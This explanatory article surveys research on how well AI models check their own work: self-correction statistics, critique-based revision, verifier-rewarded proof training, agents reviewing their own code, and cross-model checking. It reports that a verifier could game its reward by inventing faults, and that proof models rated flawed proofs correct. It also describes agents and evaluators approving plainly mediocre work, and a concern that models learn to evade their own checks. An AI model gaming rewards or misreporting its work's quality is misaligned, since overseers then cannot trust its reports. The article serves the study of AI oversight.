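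Without the rewriting and the comparisons, models of that period were poor checkers. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases from the errors that remained in their own experiments and gave them to other models to check. GPT-4o identified 31% of the wrong solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%, and o1-preview 69%. The cases were chosen to be hard, but a checker most needs to catch errors of this kind.

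### Critique and revision

Revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a model repairs a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

If a model's initial answers are 80% correct, revision raises its accuracy only when the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than four times the share of right answers it spoils. If they are 97% correct, the share it fixes must be more than about 32 times the share it spoils.

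*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. Some earlier reports of success had relied on feedback based on the correct answers, which a deployed model doesn't have. Tyen and colleagues then traced much of the difficulty to finding errors. Models often overlooked mistakes but could identify them when told where to look.

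More recent models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without tools or outside feedback. The table gives results, as percentages of the questions, for the smallest Claude 4.5 model, Haiku, and for Google's Gemini Pro (version 3 on the first two tasks, 2.5 on the third).

| Task and model | Right before | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right after |
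|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (SAT), Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Logic (SAT), Gemini Pro | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice, Gemini Pro | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice, Gemini Pro | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

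In the logic task, where a proposed solution is easy to check, revision almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Haiku first answered 11% of the questions correctly. When revising, it replaced the right answer on 8.5% of the questions, or 77% of those it had right. Most of those right answers were probably guesses that it replaced with other guesses. Gemini Pro replaced 27% of its right answers. Its small gains on both multiple-choice tests were not statistically significant.

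Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as taking the most common of several answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from judging the first answer.

Models can also invent faults. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested five models without extended reasoning on materials science problems. When the models revised their solutions, they improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct. Revision did the most damage on easy questions, as the formula predicts, because more of the original answers were right.

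Reasoning models have less to gain from a separate revision because they already revise as they work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1 to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model can write these phrases without doing any useful checking, but Tsui also found that reasoning models recover from most planted errors. The reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from checking their own finished answers again. For current reasoning models, the evidence suggests that a separate revision helps slightly on average, with a real risk of making correct answers wrong on questions near the limit of the models' knowledge.

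A better critique can help a weaker model. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique before the revision raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on 500 mathematics problems from 55.6% to 58.0%. *ToolRM* (2025) tested critics on a small Qwen3 model that had to call software functions correctly. When the model revised its answers using critiques from a specially trained critic, its accuracy was 11.4 points higher than with no critique. A reasoning model of the same size as the critic, but without the special training, came within 2 points of that result, so most of the benefit came from having a separate critic that reasons rather than from the training.

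### Self-judgment as a training signal

Developers can also use a model's verdicts to train it, by rewarding the answers it approves. An error the model misses then does more damage than it would in filtering, because training will make that kind of error more common.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek faced this problem with mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians first scored model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score *s*, with a reward of 1 − |*s′* − *s*| for a prediction *s′*. But the verifier could earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to check whether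 the listed faults exist.

Next they trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When this model had to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made honest assessment part of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

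*R*<sub>proof</sub> is the verifier's score for the proof, *R*<sub>score</sub> measures how closely the model's own score matches the verifier's, and *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the quality of the model's written assessment. The reward is zero if the reply breaks the required format. A worthless proof gets a reward of 0 if the model rates it perfect and 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

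As the model improved, its errors became harder to find, and expert scoring became too slow. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced expert scoring with many independent analyses by the verifier, each checked by meta-verification. They labeled a proof flawed if enough analyses found a fault that passed this check, and correct if none did. This method catches errors that the verifier detects only occasionally, but a proof with an error that it always misses would enter the training data labeled as correct.

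The loop relies on expert judgment at several points. Mathematicians supplied the first scores, rated the first analyses, checked the automatic labels, which agreed well with their own, and graded the final contest proofs. Those final grades are the best evidence that the method worked, because no model in the loop produced them. According to those grades, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Other results in the paper are less independent. For example, the quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier that scored them had also supplied part of the verifier's reward.

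For the contests, a single model wrote 64 proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Every proof of a fully solved problem passed all 64 checks, and on unsolved problems the model could usually identify real faults in its own work. A model can therefore use the same weights to write proofs and to judge them strictly, at least after training that rewards doing so.

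The link between self-evaluation and correctness is simpler when a program can check the answer. In Chen and colleagues' training on self-verification, for example, the reward depends on known final answers.

OpenAI keeps the checker it uses in training separate from the code reviewer it gives to users. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a training check should catch as many errors as possible, even if that means false alarms, and can use extra information about the task. A model trained against the users' reviewer might learn to pass its review instead of writing better code. They watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but have no direct way to measure this.

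### Agents that review their own work

Self-review is already routine in software development. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 proposed code changes that an AI agent had written and an AI had reviewed. In about four fifths of them, the only AI reviewer was the same product that wrote the code. The share varied by product. GitHub's Copilot reviewed nearly all of its own changes, while a different product reviewed almost all of Claude Code's. A product can run several models, so these figures do not show how often a model reviewed its own code.

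At OpenAI, the agents that write and review code are both called Codex and run on the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote. Edits followed 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

Trębacz and colleagues tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that is often wrong. If 98% of changes are sound, a check with the error rates from the first example in this section will be wrong about 86% of the changes it flags. But a reviewer that flags fewer changes also misses more faults, so a clean review is weaker evidence that the code is correct, and Trębacz and colleagues warn users not to treat it as a guarantee.

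*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises them until those agents all approve. Human review is optional. Codex also runs the application, works through its screens in a browser and reads its logs, and its code must pass automated tests of its structure. The account gives no defect rates with and without the agents' reviews, so it does not show how much the reviews add to these other checks.

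Anthropic reported that when it built whole applications with Claude, agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in visual design, where no test can show that they are wrong. A separate evaluating agent was also lenient. In early runs, it found real problems, then justified approving the work anyway. Anthropic had to compare its verdicts with a person's and rewrite its instructions several times before it graded reasonably. Anthropic still found this far easier than making the writing agent critical of its own work.

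The evaluator caught important faults, such as a record button in a music program that did not record anything. Claude also produced a working game with the full system, after a single agent had produced a broken one. But the full system cost over 20 times as much and added a planning agent as well as an evaluator, so the comparison does not show how much separating the writer from the judge helped. With a stronger Claude model, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably but remained useful for harder ones.

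Google DeepMind used a similar division in Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics. Its verifier looks for flaws in each candidate proof and sends it back for revision. The agent can also report that it has failed, which Google DeepMind (2026) says saved researchers' time. However, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, the paper on the system, warns that Aletheia makes more errors than human experts even with its verifier (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

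### What a fresh context can fix

Developers can easily move a review into a new conversation. The prompt for OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* also attributes the change to another engineer. Both steps are meant to reduce a model's leniency towards its own earlier turn. That leniency lowered GPT-5's AUROC on its own code patches.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song Tae-Eun tested the remedy on a broader task. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and compared four kinds of review by the same model.

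| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat reviewing twice in the original session, but did not clearly beat reviewing once there. The first version of the paper reported an advantage over a single review, but the difference was no longer significant after Song excluded one run whose records could not be verified. The figures in the last column may be too low, because reviewers got no credit for finding genuine faults that Song had not planted.

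These results are compatible with those for code patches. The errors here were planted, so the model was not judging its own mistakes, and the reviewer had to find each error rather than give an overall rating. A fresh context removes a reason to approve bad work but adds no knowledge, and a reviewer that has not seen the original request may also miss a failure to follow it.

### How independent is a different model?

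A second model can catch errors that come from the first model's particular gaps, and bias towards its own output is not a problem because it is checking another model's work. Lu and colleagues compared checkers for 21 models and found that checkers from a different family brought the largest gains, followed by checkers from the same family and then models checking themselves. Checkers were also more likely to accept a wrong solution when their own solutions resembled those of the model being checked. Part of the advantage of using a different family probably comes from ability, because a strong model that checks other families mostly sees the work of weaker models, which has more room for improvement and errors that are easier to spot.

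Different models still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models shared wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture, and more accurate models also did so, even across companies. The strongest available checker may therefore also be the one most likely to share the generating model's remaining errors.

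The overlap makes a second check less useful. With the better of the two illustrative checks, 95% of the answers that pass are right. Adding a second check with the same pass rates raises that to 99% if the two checks' errors are independent, but only to 97% if the second check passes 60% of the wrong answers that got past the first.

A different type of judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial judges of another type and found that the language models also made nearly all of one commercial judge's confident errors. Some of this agreement may reflect doubtful human labels, since the labelers disagreed on some cases.

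### Tests, tools and proofs

Running a program gives the checker information it cannot get by rereading. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 search the whole codebase and run code, it found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a similar loop in physics, where the model writes code to test its mathematical steps numerically and abandons those that fail.

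Tools such as tests and numerical checks can catch errors that the model would accept if it checked from memory, because their results don't depend on the model's opinion. But they cover only what someone thought to test. If the model misunderstood the task, tests it wrote may contain the same misunderstanding. Numerical checks also can't establish that an abstract argument holds in every case.

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a model's proof. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini produced a proof of a result in plasma physics, Claude helped to translate it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and the kernel checked it. Practically no errors in the proof itself get past this check,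 whichever model wrote it and however confident that model was.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), a model judges this by comparing the Lean statement directly with the original and by having another agent translate the Lean code back into ordinary language for comparison. This is still self-evaluation, but of a much shorter text. A mathematician can read a theorem's statement in minutes, whereas checking thousands of lines of proof by hand could take weeks.

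### Measuring the pass rate on the model's own errors

Few tasks come with a proof checker, so developers usually have to estimate how many wrong answers a check will pass. That rate depends on both the checker and the source of the errors, so a rate measured on planted errors or another model's mistakes may be much too low for a model checking its own work. OpenAI's automated code reviewer found a larger share of known faults in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to reason.

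Even that test was probably too easy. An earlier OpenAI reviewer had found all its known faults, and people had confirmed them, so the test left out any fault that both the earlier and later reviewers miss. A fair test takes a random sample of the model's real outputs and establishes which are wrong using evidence from outside the model, such as expert review, tests or later failures in use.

The sample has to be large because only the wrong outputs can be used to measure the rate at which the check passes errors. If a model is right 95% of the time, 1,000 outputs will contain about 50 errors. If the check passes 10 of them, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 31%. A new version of the model will make different errors, so the developer will have to measure the rate again.
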